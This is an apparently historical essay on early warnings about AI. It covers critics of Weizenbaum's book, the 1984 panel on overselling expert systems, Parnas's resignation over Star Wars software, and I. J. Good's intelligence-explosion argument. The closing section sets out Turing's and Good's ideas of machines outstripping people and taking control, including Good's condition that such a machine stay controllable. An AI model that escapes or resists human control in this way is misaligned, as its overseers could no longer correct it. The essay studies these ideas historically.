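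Kuipers reached Weizenbaum's conclusion in a form that engineers could accept, but he changed it by basing it on a technical gulf, which later engineers may close. Language models have since learned much of the shared culture he had in mind from enormous amounts of human writing, so his objection is weaker now than in 1976. Weizenbaum's objection does not depend on how much text a machine has learned from. In 2008, a few weeks before his death, he told a panel at Davos what an artificial companion lacked: "She was never a child."

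Buchanan questioned the first of the three steps. He wrote that it is not always right to treat people as whole persons, since voting works by treating them as anonymous. He also thought that Weizenbaum's test for research was far too broad, because almost any work interesting enough to matter in the next century would have side effects that nobody could foresee. He was most distressed by the idea that a scientist might stop research without giving reasons, because the public and its legislators could not make informed decisions if scientists refused to explain their own.

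Buchanan preferred Wiener, who had raised the same concerns in less inflammatory books and wanted a sensible division of work between people and computers. He then turned Weizenbaum's complaint into questions for computer scientists about how a program can give a manager enough information to take responsibility for its output, and how it can show the limits of its knowledge. He argued that a program becomes less dangerous if people can inspect its reasoning and ask about its assumptions. The questions are good, but turning a warning into research questions lets the field absorb it, because a researcher can work on them for a whole career without giving up a single project.

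Lederberg (1976) found one persuasive idea in the book, that compassion and judgment depend on a lifetime of having been human. He thought the rest overreached. Biologists had once held that chemistry could never explain how cells reproduce, he wrote, and that belief had delayed the discovery of the structure of DNA. He also disputed the lesson Weizenbaum drew from Nazi Germany, arguing that the Nazis had not thought of people as machines but had believed in a special vital force and claimed more than an equal share of it for their own people. He agreed with Weizenbaum that speech recognition might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but wrote that it could also free millions of office workers from typing up other people's words.

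In a revised version, *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Lederberg added a paragraph with two questions about computer therapy. Weizenbaum had never asked them, though they were the questions his argument most needed. Lederberg asked whether users are really confused, or whether many of them know perfectly well that they are talking to themselves and find it useful anyway. He also asked whether anyone can show by experiment that the therapy helps at a reasonable cost. Lederberg was sceptical himself, but he did not think his scepticism justified dismissing computer therapy conclusively.

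The New York Times Book Review accepted Lederberg's review but, as far as he knew, never printed it. Buchanan then arranged to publish it at Stanford with his own and McCarthy's. In September Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan that Buchanan's review was deep enough to deserve a careful answer, but that he had no time to write one. He added that McCarthy seemed disinclined to modify his review, or to correct it, as Weizenbaum would put it. Lederberg (1976) mentioned changing one sentence in his own review after Weizenbaum pointed out an unintended reading. The revision lacks a sentence from the March version that said people who deify machines "deserve the human sacrifices that may result". That was probably the sentence he changed, and Weizenbaum, a refugee from the Nazis, had good reason to object to it.

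### Allies, and a second readership

The New Republic describes Weizenbaum as a "cranky prophet in the biblical mold". Loeb disputes that he was a lone figure, citing his letters to Lewis Mumford, a well-known critic of technology who read the whole manuscript. Weizenbaum belonged to a community of writers, many of them also refugees from Nazi Germany, who doubted that technical progress was the same as human progress. McCarthy complained that Weizenbaum had learned his writing style from Mumford, which delighted Weizenbaum.

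Almost all of these allies worked outside computing, though, and his support within the field was mostly private. In March 1976 Weizenbaum told Mumford that many colleagues had thanked him for the book and shared his concerns, but had never voiced them in public. He found this sad. The published reviews therefore probably make the field look more united against him than it was.

Weizenbaum had tenure and stayed at MIT until he retired in 1988. Heeding him would have been harder on other people, above all Colby and the speech researchers, who would have had to abandon their projects. The harm to Weizenbaum was mainly personal. According to The New Republic, colleagues called him a "carbon-based chauvinist", and by 1978 he was telling Mumford that the world was getting worse exponentially while his efforts could grow only linearly. He criticized others just as harshly. In a 1983 exchange in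 The New York Review of Books, he called the faults of a book co-written by Edward Feigenbaum, the computer scientist who had first introduced him to Colby, "simply indefensible".

People's readiness to see a mind in a program, which Weizenbaum warned about, is now commonly called the "ELIZA effect". Interest in the rest of his argument revived when chatbots became common. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) presents him as having seen early what readers need to see now. But Sarasin (2022), who reread the German edition of his book from cover to cover, found it backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory.

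The New Republic begins its own reassessment with a story from 2023, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice. A few days later, the company's head of safety wrote on X that she had had an emotional conversation with it about stress and had felt "heard & warm". She added that she had never tried therapy, but that this was probably it. Like Weizenbaum's secretary, she knew that she was talking to a program, and she knew far more than the secretary about how such programs work. Weizenbaum was therefore right to abandon his 1966 expectation that a program would lose this effect on people once it was explained to them.

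Neither story shows that the conversation did any harm. Both women seem to have known what they were talking to and valued it anyway, a possibility Lederberg raised in his first question. Answering his second question requires trials with patients. Good results would satisfy McCarthy's conditions for a computer therapist, but they would not have satisfied Weizenbaum. He thought the damage would be to people's idea of what a human being is, which a trial that measures symptoms would not detect.

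## The 1984 warning that expert systems were oversold

Two of the scientists who reviewed Weizenbaum's book in 1976, Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan, had earlier helped Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford build DENDRAL, which many people regard as the first expert system. Feigenbaum's team asked chemists how they worked out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements, and turned the answers into rules a computer could follow. According to *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the DARPA programme of that name, Feigenbaum concluded that the program's success depended mainly on the amount and quality of the expert knowledge it contained.

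### Two rules and an unplugged pump

An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. In an invented example, a program for diagnosing faults in central heating has two rules:

1. If the boiler is running and the radiators are cold, then the water is not circulating.
2. If the water is not circulating and the pump is silent, then the pump needs replacing.

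A householder types in that the boiler is running, the radiators are cold and the pump is silent. The first rule applies, so the inference engine adds that rule's conclusion to the list of facts. The second rule now applies too, so the program prints that the pump needs replacing. This is called forward chaining. An engine can also chain backwards, starting from a possible conclusion and prompting the householder for the facts that would support it.

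If someone has unplugged the pump to use the socket for a vacuum cleaner, the program gives the same answer, and the householder buys a new pump. A heating engineer would have checked the plug, but might never have thought to mention it in an interview. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives this as the reason expert systems were brittle, meaning that they often failed in new situations. The experts relied on common sense without realizing it, so it never got into the rules.

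A third rule about plugs would fix this fault but not the next one. Rules also took a lot of work to produce. The 475 rules in MYCIN, a program for medical diagnosis, took twenty person-years, or about two working weeks each.

By 1984 the boom was well under way despite these limits. The CBS Evening News had reported in September 1983 that an expert system called PROSPECTOR had helped a company find molybdenum in Washington State. Companies were luring students out of graduate school with salaries of $30,000. DARPA's new Strategic Computing Program was about to triple the computing office's annual AI funding, from $14 million to $44 million.

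The programme's planners chose three military applications: a driverless land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Some computer scientists objected to these choices. All three applications depended on expert systems. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and processed 50 to 100 rules a second, while DARPA wanted 30,000 rules and a speed of 12,000 a second. It also wanted a ready-made, general-purpose system to which a programmer could add the knowledge for any particular job.

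### McDermott on names

Drew McDermott had warned his colleagues about a related habit in April 1976, a month after McCarthy circulated his attack on Weizenbaum. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained about "wishful mnemonics", the flattering names that researchers gave to parts of their programs. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs to be proved and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince someone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

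Weizenbaum had worried about users who saw a mind in a simple program, while McDermott thought that the programmers were fooling themselves. His remedy was easy to adopt, since a researcher could rename a loop without giving up a grant. He also softened his criticism by adding that most AI workers were responsible people, then joked that "to say anything good about anyone is beyond the scope of this paper".

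People remembered the phrase "wishful mnemonics" better than they followed the advice to avoid them. In 2021 Mitchell still found them in the names of tests, such as a "reading comprehension" dataset that programs could do well on through statistical shortcuts. "Expert system" is arguably another, since the program matches facts to rules but is named after the person who supplied the rules.

### The panel in Austin

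In 1984 McDermott, by then at Yale, chaired a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas. The transcript appeared in *AI Magazine* the following year as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), *The Dark Ages of AI*. McDermott described "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years, then set out a worst case for the next five. Strategic Computing would collapse as its autonomous vehicles failed to move. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large government effort to build computers for AI, would fail, and the Japanese government would abandon computing. Every start-up would fail, large companies such as Texas Instruments would lose interest, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were already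 calling this the "AI Winter".

McDermott then said he did not think this was very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". Mitchell leaves that sentence out when she quotes the passage as a warning that came true. He still wanted the field to take precautions, but described them only as "disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier, and said yes when a former student asked him whether doomsday was coming. He described meeting a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-systems companies. The developer believed such programs could hold everything a person knows. Schank told him nobody knew how to do that yet, and the developer replied, "No, but that's what expert systems are."

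Schank thought the danger came from large companies. Many were setting up AI groups, often staffed by people who had read a book about the subject and had little other training. When these groups disappointed their employers, he expected company presidents to complain to the Secretary of Defense, bypassing the DARPA officials who understood the work. He also worried about people leaving science for product development. A DARPA representative had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on.

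John McCarthy had made much the same complaint as president of the AAAI. In *AI Needs More Emphasis on Basic Research* (1983), he wrote that too few people were doing basic research, and that even the practical goals set for the next ten years needed more of it. But Schank was involved in the commerce he criticized. He had just started an educational software company, and said of an earlier venture that he "got scared and started a company at the same time".

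John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, the builder of XCON (not the McDermott who chaired the panel), opposed the warning most clearly. He doubted that disappointed customers would take away research money. Customers might expect programs to do too much, think a day's training was enough to build one, assume every project would succeed, or expect a finished system never to make a mistake. In each case, he argued, they would learn better and still be glad of whatever help they got.

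A member of the audience then asked him to name successful expert systems other than XCON, which was "fast becoming ancient history". He was defending the technology's record and named several, but admitted that he did not know how much most of them were used or what they saved.

Ron Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI programmes, was also optimistic. He expected many failures and a shake-out among the companies, but thought a few important successes would keep the money coming. He described the people running the government's projects as "pretty level-headed". When someone asked whether DARPA might drop speech recognition again, as it had in the 1970s, Ohlander put the chances of anything like that at "nil", partly because the agency's director, Robert Cooper, strongly supported the work. Cooper left in July 1985, two months before the transcript appeared in print.

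M. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, raised a different subject, the public's fear of AI. At a seminar that week, he had heard members of the public discuss AI and found them afraid of surveillance, of losing their jobs and of becoming cogs in a machine. He told the researchers to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". He said it was no use arguing that robots, not AI, were putting people out of factory jobs, because AI researchers were designing the robots' vision. He added that people expected physicists to care about arms control and chemists to care about toxic waste. No other panellist took this up. Schank, who spoke next, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and moved on to business.

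### Was Minsky there?

A familiar account of this event names a different set of people. An archived 2014 copy of Wikipedia's article *AI winter* names Schank and Marvin Minsky as the two researchers who warned the business community that disappointment would certainly follow. IndiaAI's *Exploring the impact of AI winter in AI history*, on an Indian government portal, repeats this account.

Minsky was not on the panel, and his name appears once in the transcript by McDermott and colleagues, when Waldrop mentions him as a fellow guest at the seminar on public attitudes. There were few business people there either, judging by a speaker from a Fortune 50 company, who said from the floor that he or she was "probably one of the few business people still here".

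The mistake makes the warning seem more authoritative and more confident than it was. Minsky was a founder of the field, and "certainly" is much stronger than McDermott's "I don't think".

### The worst case five years on

Strategic Computing did not collapse within five years, although parts of it did badly. Its investment in general-purpose expert systems had disappointing results, according to Roland and Shiman. DARPA had hired two Californian start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build these systems. Teknowledge's system came in late and lacked much of what the company had promised, and the parts of IntelliCorp's system did not fit together. Computer vision also fell well short of its targets, but speech recognition and language understanding exceeded theirs and went into practical use.

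In September 1987 Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. He had argued that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks, not through any general principle of intelligence. He summoned DARPA's contractors one at a time to a hotel dining hall, where each had fifteen minutes to justify its funding. IntelliCorp's research leader called it "Kafkaesque". Schwartz continued the existing contracts at reduced funding, but told both companies to expect no more money for their expert-system tools. Roland and Shiman call their chapter on the programme's last years "The Disappearance of Strategic Computing", and "disappearance" is more accurate than "collapse".

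In May 1985 the autonomous vehicle covered about a kilometre of road in just under 18 minutes, slower than a person walks. Shadows, dirt on the road and autumn sunlight glinting off pebbles in the tarmac confused its vision system that year. The engineers then overhauled the system, and it worked much better. By November 1987 the vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour and could steer around plastic dustbins. DARPA still cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase. The army had shown little interest, and one officer complained that a large, slow, white vehicle would make an easy target.

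McDermott had therefore picked the right project but was wrong about why it would fail. A reviewer from Carnegie Mellon complained that the contractor spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques that would get it through the next public demonstration. The vehicle met its targets, but it produced less new science than DARPA had wanted and nothing the army was ready to use.

According to Mitchell, Japan's Fifth Generation project ran into the same brittleness problems as the American programmes. Its original goals faded in the 1990s, after McDermott's five years had passed, and the Japanese government did not abandon computing. Most of the American start-ups failed. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp survived, largely by going back to consulting and building custom systems for individual clients. Texas Instruments kept working for DARPA on speech recognition for pilots.

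McDermott's prediction about research money was his least accurate. Federal spending on AI research more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, according to the National Research Council. Schwartz's cuts were severe for the people who faced them, but it was still possible to get money for AI.

Roland and Shiman trace the trouble mainly to business, as Schank had predicted. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed when ordinary workstations overtook them, and start-ups could not produce software as fast as their investors expected. John McDermott had considered managers and users, who might be content with a program that was merely useful, but venture capitalists also needed a return. Schwartz, however, had his own scientific objections, so his cuts are not good evidence for Schank's scenario, in which company presidents complain to the Pentagon.

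### Why so little changed

Everyone in the Austin room stood to lose from an AI winter, so a warning about one should have been easy to accept. The warning was weak partly because McDermott thought the worst case unlikely and two of the panellists argued that the money would probably continue. He also asked for nothing that anyone could publicly refuse. Schank made a more definite proposal for a separate conference without sales booths or tutorials. McCarthy replied from the floor that the association already sponsored workshops and that anyone who wanted to organise one should contact him.

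The bigger obstacle was that restraint would have helped the field but hurt any researcher who practised it. A researcher who promised less risked losing a contract to someone who promised more, and would still have suffered in any later backlash. For example, when Ohlander invited proposals for DARPA contracts on expert systems in February 1984, fifty arrived. IntelliCorp, which was four years old, won about $1.3 million by offering a single tool that would acquire knowledge, make plans, reason about hypothetical situations and explain its conclusions. Researchers had worked on each of these abilities before, but nobody had tried to combine them in one program. Roland and Shiman find it remarkable that this proposal and Teknowledge's were the best available. A more modest proposal would have been more honest but would probably have had less chance of winning.

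Ohlander was therefore judging whether expectations were reasonable while paying companies to meet very high ones. He could still have been sincere. His office existed to fund high-risk work, and some of that work, including speech recognition, succeeded.

Changing the name was the precaution that did spread. The speaker from the Fortune 50 company told the panel that its four-person AI group knew "very little" about AI and was already trying to drop the term "AI" and to say "knowledge systems" instead of "expert systems". When Mitchell finished a doctorate in 1990, she was advised to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off job applications. McDermott had asked for plainer names in 1976 so that researchers would have to prove what their programs could do, but by 1990 people were choosing new names to avoid the reputation of the old one.

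## Computer scientists against automated missile defence, 1981 to 1987

While the researchers on the Austin panel worried that AI would disappoint its sponsors, another group of computer scientists worried that military sponsors would believe the promises about AI and trust computers with decisions about nuclear war.

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His administration set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars, to study a system of sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, that would shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. The system would have little time to do this. According to the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985*, a report by an official panel on the project's computing, a missile is easiest to find during the few minutes when its engines burn. It then releases about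 ten warheads, possibly with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Once a warhead reenters the atmosphere, the system may have 40 seconds left to hit it.

Software would therefore have to detect the launch, calculate the missiles' paths, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check for hits. Programmers normally find their mistakes by watching a program in use, but a realistic trial of this software would have required a nuclear attack.

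### A mailing list at Xerox

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of a mailing list that researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) started in 1981 for people concerned about nuclear war. Finn and DuPont (2020) tell its history in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*. Severo Ornstein, one of the founders, had worked early in his career on SAGE, a military computer system for air defence. Students and researchers from Stanford joined the discussions, and the group chose its name in the summer of 1982. It copied the structure of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an organisation of doctors against nuclear war.

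Several leading members knew AI research firsthand. Terry Winograd of Stanford had written SHRDLU, a well-known program of about 1970 that followed typed English instructions to move blocks on a simulated table. Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, wrote his doctoral thesis at MIT on programs that can reason about their own operation. Lucy Suchman, who co-directed the Palo Alto chapter, was an anthropologist at Xerox PARC. Xerox's money gave the PARC members some independence, and Finn and DuPont note that working there was a known way to avoid the pressure to apply for DARPA funding.

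CPSR's members disagreed about whether to argue that computerised nuclear weapons were wrong or that they would not work. Suchman often led these discussions. Smith strongly favoured the second argument, and CPSR mostly used it in public. In an early newspaper advertisement, CPSR warned that computer failure or human error "could accidentally trigger a nuclear war".

The technical argument let computer scientists speak as experts, and people who did not object to weapons could agree with it. But opposing a weapon because it is unreliable gives its builders a reason to make it reliable.

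In 1984 Ornstein, Smith and Suchman criticised Strategic Computing, DARPA's military AI programme, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They wrote that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations", and concluded that nobody should use them for decisions that could have devastating consequences. Many other computer scientists, including some at PARC, supported the programme because they thought it could change their field for generations.

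### A resignation

The warning that reached the newspapers came from David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, not an AI researcher. He had long consulted for the US Navy and had helped develop the battle software for its A-7 attack aircraft. In June 1985 the SDI office appointed him to its panel on battle-management computing, at $1,000 a day. He attended one meeting and resigned on 28 June. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, no other scientist hired by the SDI office was known to have quit.

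Parnas's letter is in a White House file at the Reagan Library, *CHRON September 1985 (3)* (1985). He wrote that no system of the kind being studied could meet the project's goals, and that the SDI office was the wrong body to fund the research. He said almost everyone he knew in the military-industrial complex saw SDI as a new "pot of gold", and admitted that he liked money and technical challenges too. He warned that the office would struggle to find unbiased experts. He thought scientists had a duty to tell the president that "we have no technological magic". He sent copies to Reagan's science adviser, and in September a member of the National Security Council staff attached the letter to a memo for a senior colleague.

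Commander James Offutt, the official who received the resignation, thought it "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable enough, Mohr (1985) reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*. But he said that SDI was a research programme and that the panel's job was to look for better techniques. He was convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic tests.

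### The essays on software

Parnas had enclosed eight short essays with his letter. Parnas (1985) published them together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

In the first, he explained why software is less reliable than other products of engineering. Engineers can describe most physical structures with continuous functions, in which a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. To take an invented example, a shelf that holds 10 kilograms and 12 kilograms will also hold 11. A program that handles 10 and 12 correctly may fail at 11 because one line of code treats that number differently. Somebody would have to check every case to be sure that the program works, and a large program has far too many cases to check.

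The second essay was about SDI itself. Programmers would have to make assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of an attack. The enemy could also destroy part of the network, so nobody could know in advance which computers would be running. Parnas wrote that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam programmers had left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A half-hour missile war would leave no time for such repairs.

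In the third essay, Parnas described programming as a craft of trial and error, in which companies release a program when they are finding new mistakes slowly enough, without knowing that it is correct. The fourth covered his own attempt to do better, which began in 1977 when two Navy laboratories asked him to build a second version of a working program by the best academic methods. The schedule allowed two to four years, but the work was still going on in 1985. The methods reduced errors without eliminating them, and they depended on experience with similar systems, which nobody had for SDI. Parnas wrote that he was "not a modest man", but said he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted.

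### What Parnas said about AI

Parnas devoted the fifth essay to AI because the SDI office was considering it for the battle-management software. He distinguished two meanings of the term. "AI-1" is the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve, and "AI-2" is the rule-based programming used in expert systems. A speech-recognition program that uses probability theory counts as AI-1 but not AI-2.

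Parnas had seen outstanding work in AI-1. The researchers had succeeded by studying each problem closely and using sound scientific methods, but other computer scientists used the same methods. He could find no body of techniques unique to AI that would be of use to SDI. He also pointed out that people stop calling a program AI once they understand how it works.

David Parnas called the methods of "AI-2", his term for rule-based programming, "dangerous". He argued that the rules experts supply are inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and that programmers add another rule whenever they find a case the old ones don't cover. The result is a program that nobody understands well, and "one never knows when the program will fail". He trusted such programs even less than badly organised conventional ones. When he examined researchers' claims closely, he found spectacular results on a few obvious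 cases, with the rest left as "extensions for future researchers".

Parnas was unimpressed even by XCON, which was widely cited as the success of expert systems. He had read that it had become a "maintenance nightmare" and thought a conventional program could do the job better. This criticism was the weakest part of his essay, because he cited one paper about XCON's upkeep and did not mention the savings its owner reported.

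His last point was much stronger. Building an expert system requires an expert to interview, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. He did not discuss programs that learn from examples, such as Samuel's checkers player, but Wiener had already explained in 1960 why a machine could not learn nuclear war from experience.

Even McCarthy, who supported SDI, did not think it depended on AI. *sdi debate* (1987), a page of notes in his files, includes the remark that the system "Doesn't need either AI or automatic verification", although both might help.

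In the sixth essay Parnas dismissed the hope that computers would write the software from a specification. In the seventh he rejected mathematical proof, because the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Both techniques have improved greatly since then, but they would not have overcome his other objection, that nobody knew enough about the attack to write a reliable specification.

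Parnas wrote the eighth essay for people who had told him that the software could not be built but that the project might fund some good research. He called this a "pretense". He wrote that the officials who chose the projects did not understand what they were buying, that nobody on his own panel had built battle-management software, and that every panel member stood to profit if the programme continued.

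### The panel's answer

Parnas had left a panel called the Eastport Study Group. One of its members, Charles Seitz of the California Institute of Technology, told the Los Angeles Times in July that he was not convinced either way. By December he and his colleagues had concluded that the necessary hardware and software "could be developed within the next several years".

They accepted much of Parnas's case. They wrote that software was developing against "inflexible limits" in complexity and reliability, and they expected no breakthrough that would make it possible to write ten million lines of error-free code. They recommended mathematical proof only for small, critical parts, such as the code that releases weapons, and agreed that nobody could test the whole system except in a war. They listed eight areas of basic research that might help, but did not include AI.

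The panel proposed redesigning the defence around software that people could write. SDI's contractors had started with the sensors and weapons, and treated battle management as an addition that would take less than 5 per cent of the budget. Their designs also relied heavily on central coordination. The panel preferred small groups of satellites that could act largely on their own, under a central command. Two satellites might then waste shots on the same missile, but the panel found that coordinating them tightly enough to prevent this would improve performance by only about 20 per cent.

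The panel also thought engineers could test one small part of a looser system and infer how the whole would behave. It compared this to testing offensive missiles. If one type has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about four-fifths to hit in a war, because a fault in one missile doesn't generally cause a fault in another.

That reasoning fails if the satellites are likely to go wrong together. Three months before the panel reported, *RISKS-1.10*, an issue of an electronic digest on computer risks, carried letters on SDI from Shore, McCarthy and Moore (1985). Martin Moore supposed that a new Soviet trick had already fooled one of a defence's 100 platforms. If the trick has a 70 per cent chance of fooling each of the others, there is about an even chance that at least 30 respond correctly. If it has a 95 per cent chance, the chance that at least ten do is below 3 per cent.

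The panel proposed using different designs and programs in different parts of the system to avoid shared faults. But it admitted that separate teams of programmers might make the same mistakes, and asked for research on how likely that was.

The two sides also judged success differently. Parnas held the project to Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete. The panel expected the first versions only to stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed, not to be "near-perfect". A defence that let through one warhead in ten might well meet the panel's standard but not Parnas's.

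The panel accepted much of what Parnas said about the difficulty of the software but rejected his conclusion. He wanted the government to stop pretending that anyone could build it, while the panel asked for prototypes, simulators and more software research. Some of the panel's advice predated his essays. The Fletcher Report, an earlier study for the government, had already told designers not to leave battle management until last, but the contractors left it until last anyway.

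### The debate at MIT and after

Parnas debated Seitz and Danny Cohen, two members of his old panel, at MIT in the autumn of 1985. CPSR's Boston chapter filmed the debate, and Bowyer summarises the film in *Video Review*. Parnas said nobody could know whether the system would work when needed. Weizenbaum, who had argued for a decade that some tasks were wrong to give to computers, supported Parnas on technical grounds. He said nobody can write software for a system whose specifications they cannot know in advance. Seitz replied that everything depended on the choice of architecture, and Cohen suggested that the software's size might even become an advantage.

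Cohen and Parnas met again on 3 December at a Senate hearing, which Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories, who also advised the project, pointed out that the American telephone network was more reliable than its individual parts. Parnas replied that people had used the network extensively, and that it did not have to work while an enemy tried to make it fail. He also said his criticisms applied to decentralised designs.

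In *Computing for SDI*, a set of drafts from July 1985, McCarthy accused the critics of misusing their authority by "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. He correctly argued that no law of computer science stops large programs from being reliable. Parnas had invited this reply by telling the Los Angeles Times about "very fundamental mathematical problems", but in his essays he relied mainly on experience and did not claim to have a theorem.

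McCarthy's best evidence was AT&T's telephone-switching software, which he said worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it end to end. In July he thought it was about 10 million instructions long. *Statement on SDI* (1985), his draft from August, gives close to 50 million lines, so he probably did not know the program well. He made his general argument in letters to three congressmen and at a press conference, where reporters asked one question about it.

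The tone of the debate worsened in 1986. Parnas and Herbert Lin, a research fellow at MIT, criticised the panel's work in *Science*, and Cohen and Seitz (1986) replied in *Star Wars Software* that each was writing "according to his own crusade". They added that the panel's job had been to give technical advice, not to propose national policy.

### The price of objecting

CPSR's members met resistance but little open punishment. The National Computer Conference refused them a booth in 1983. PARC's managers neither supported their activism nor threatened them over it. Finn and DuPont report that some members missed out on opportunities because so much of the money in computer science came from the military.

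McCarthy may have been responding to CPSR in *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (1984), a short note in his files that proposed founding an organisation with that name. It would promote useful applications of computers, such as replacing medical and legal certificates that people could forge. He mentioned neither weapons nor the existing group. He may have wanted to compete with CPSR, since it is hard to believe that a Stanford professor had never heard of an organisation to which Winograd belonged.

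Parnas had expected to lose all his military contracts. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, an interview with *Peace Magazine*, he said he had kept them but no longer wanted any from the United States (Parnas, 1987). In 1985 he had stressed that he did not object to weapons work in general, but by 1987 he thought the American military was "not a force for security in the world".

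Parnas also described scientists who knew that the defence Reagan had promised wasn't real, but told Parnas that the project was good for their laboratories. Old friends wrote to him that any way of getting more research money was legitimate. This is one man's account of people he had publicly criticised, but it is believable because the SDI office hoped to spend $33 billion on research and testing over six years. A computer scientist could speak against the project and keep a job, as Parnas did, but would find it hard to speak out while applying for a share of that money.

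### A system nobody built

The United States never built the system, as Jacky, an early critic of its software, notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*. Finn and DuPont put SDI's cost at $22 billion over eight years. Cost estimates in the 1980s had ranged from $400 billion to $800 billion.

Parnas told the Los Angeles Times in 1985 that he didn't believe anybody was going to build the system, and nobody did. This does not show that he was right about the reason, because nobody got far enough to find out whether the software would have worked. The weapons and sensors were still at the research stage when he resigned, and by the end of the decade the Cold War was fading. The government did not heed him, since it kept paying for the research for years after his essays appeared.

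The critics more plausibly changed what the project's supporters would say in public. In July 1985 Offutt was confident that simulation would solve the testing problem. In February 1986 the SDI office circulated the Eastport report with a covering memo in which it agreed that battle management might be the "long pole in the tent", the part most likely to hold up everything else.

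## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and the field's first official answer, 1965 to 2009

Critics of missile defence warned that it would not work, but some of the people who had built the first computers thought about machines that might become too capable. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for BBC radio, the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that a schoolmaster could teach with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Supposing "for the sake of argument" that such machines were possible, he said they would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He concluded that people should expect the machines "to take control" at some stage.

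Turing did not call for any action on this. He took the idea of machines taking control from Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* and joked about intellectuals who would fear for their jobs, so it is hard to tell how serious he was. He also did not explain how a machine taught by people would come to far surpass them.

I. J. Good did explain it. He was a statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre. The documentary film-maker James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on the dangers of AI, that Good had helped to build and program Bletchley's electronic machines.

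### The argument, step by step

Good sketched his idea in a 1959 report for IBM and filled in some of the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). The version that people usually quote comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People can build an "ultraintelligent" machine, which far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
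2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one.
3. The better machine could do the same, and so on. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
4. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good argued that people could build the machine if they could first match the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought this was the hard part because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and our ancestors had human form for only about a million of those years. A machine that matched a baby would then cost many times more than the lizard machine, and one that matched a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, at a cost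 of around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

This assumes that a bigger brain of the same kind will be cleverer. In his endnotes Good admitted that a very large brain might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", just as companies and countries can be too large. He thought it more likely that human brains had stopped growing for other reasons, such as the risk of making people top-heavy. His dates were wrong. By 1970 he had moved his forecast to about 1994, plus or minus ten years, as Muehlhauser records. Missing the date doesn't mean the machine is impossible. Good was also right to expect that researchers would get furthest with large artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple units.

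The step about design has a different problem. Good compared his machine with one clever person, but thousands of people design a modern computer, and others have to make and test it. A machine could outthink each engineer in the industry and still work more slowly than all of them together. Good replied in part that machines could link up and act as one, while human committees have to communicate through "the slow medium of speech". That would speed up the thinking, but not the factories or experiments. An editor of the 1962 book noted that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

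Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong, because machines could keep designing better successors without an explosion if the gains shrink fast enough. If each machine designs a successor 20 per cent more capable than itself, the tenth successor is more than six times as capable as the original. If each gain is instead half the one before (20 per cent, then 10, then 5), no successor ever becomes even one and a half times as capable as the original. Good gave no evidence about which pattern to expect. Almost half a century later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who believed in the explosion, still called this question "An Open Problem".

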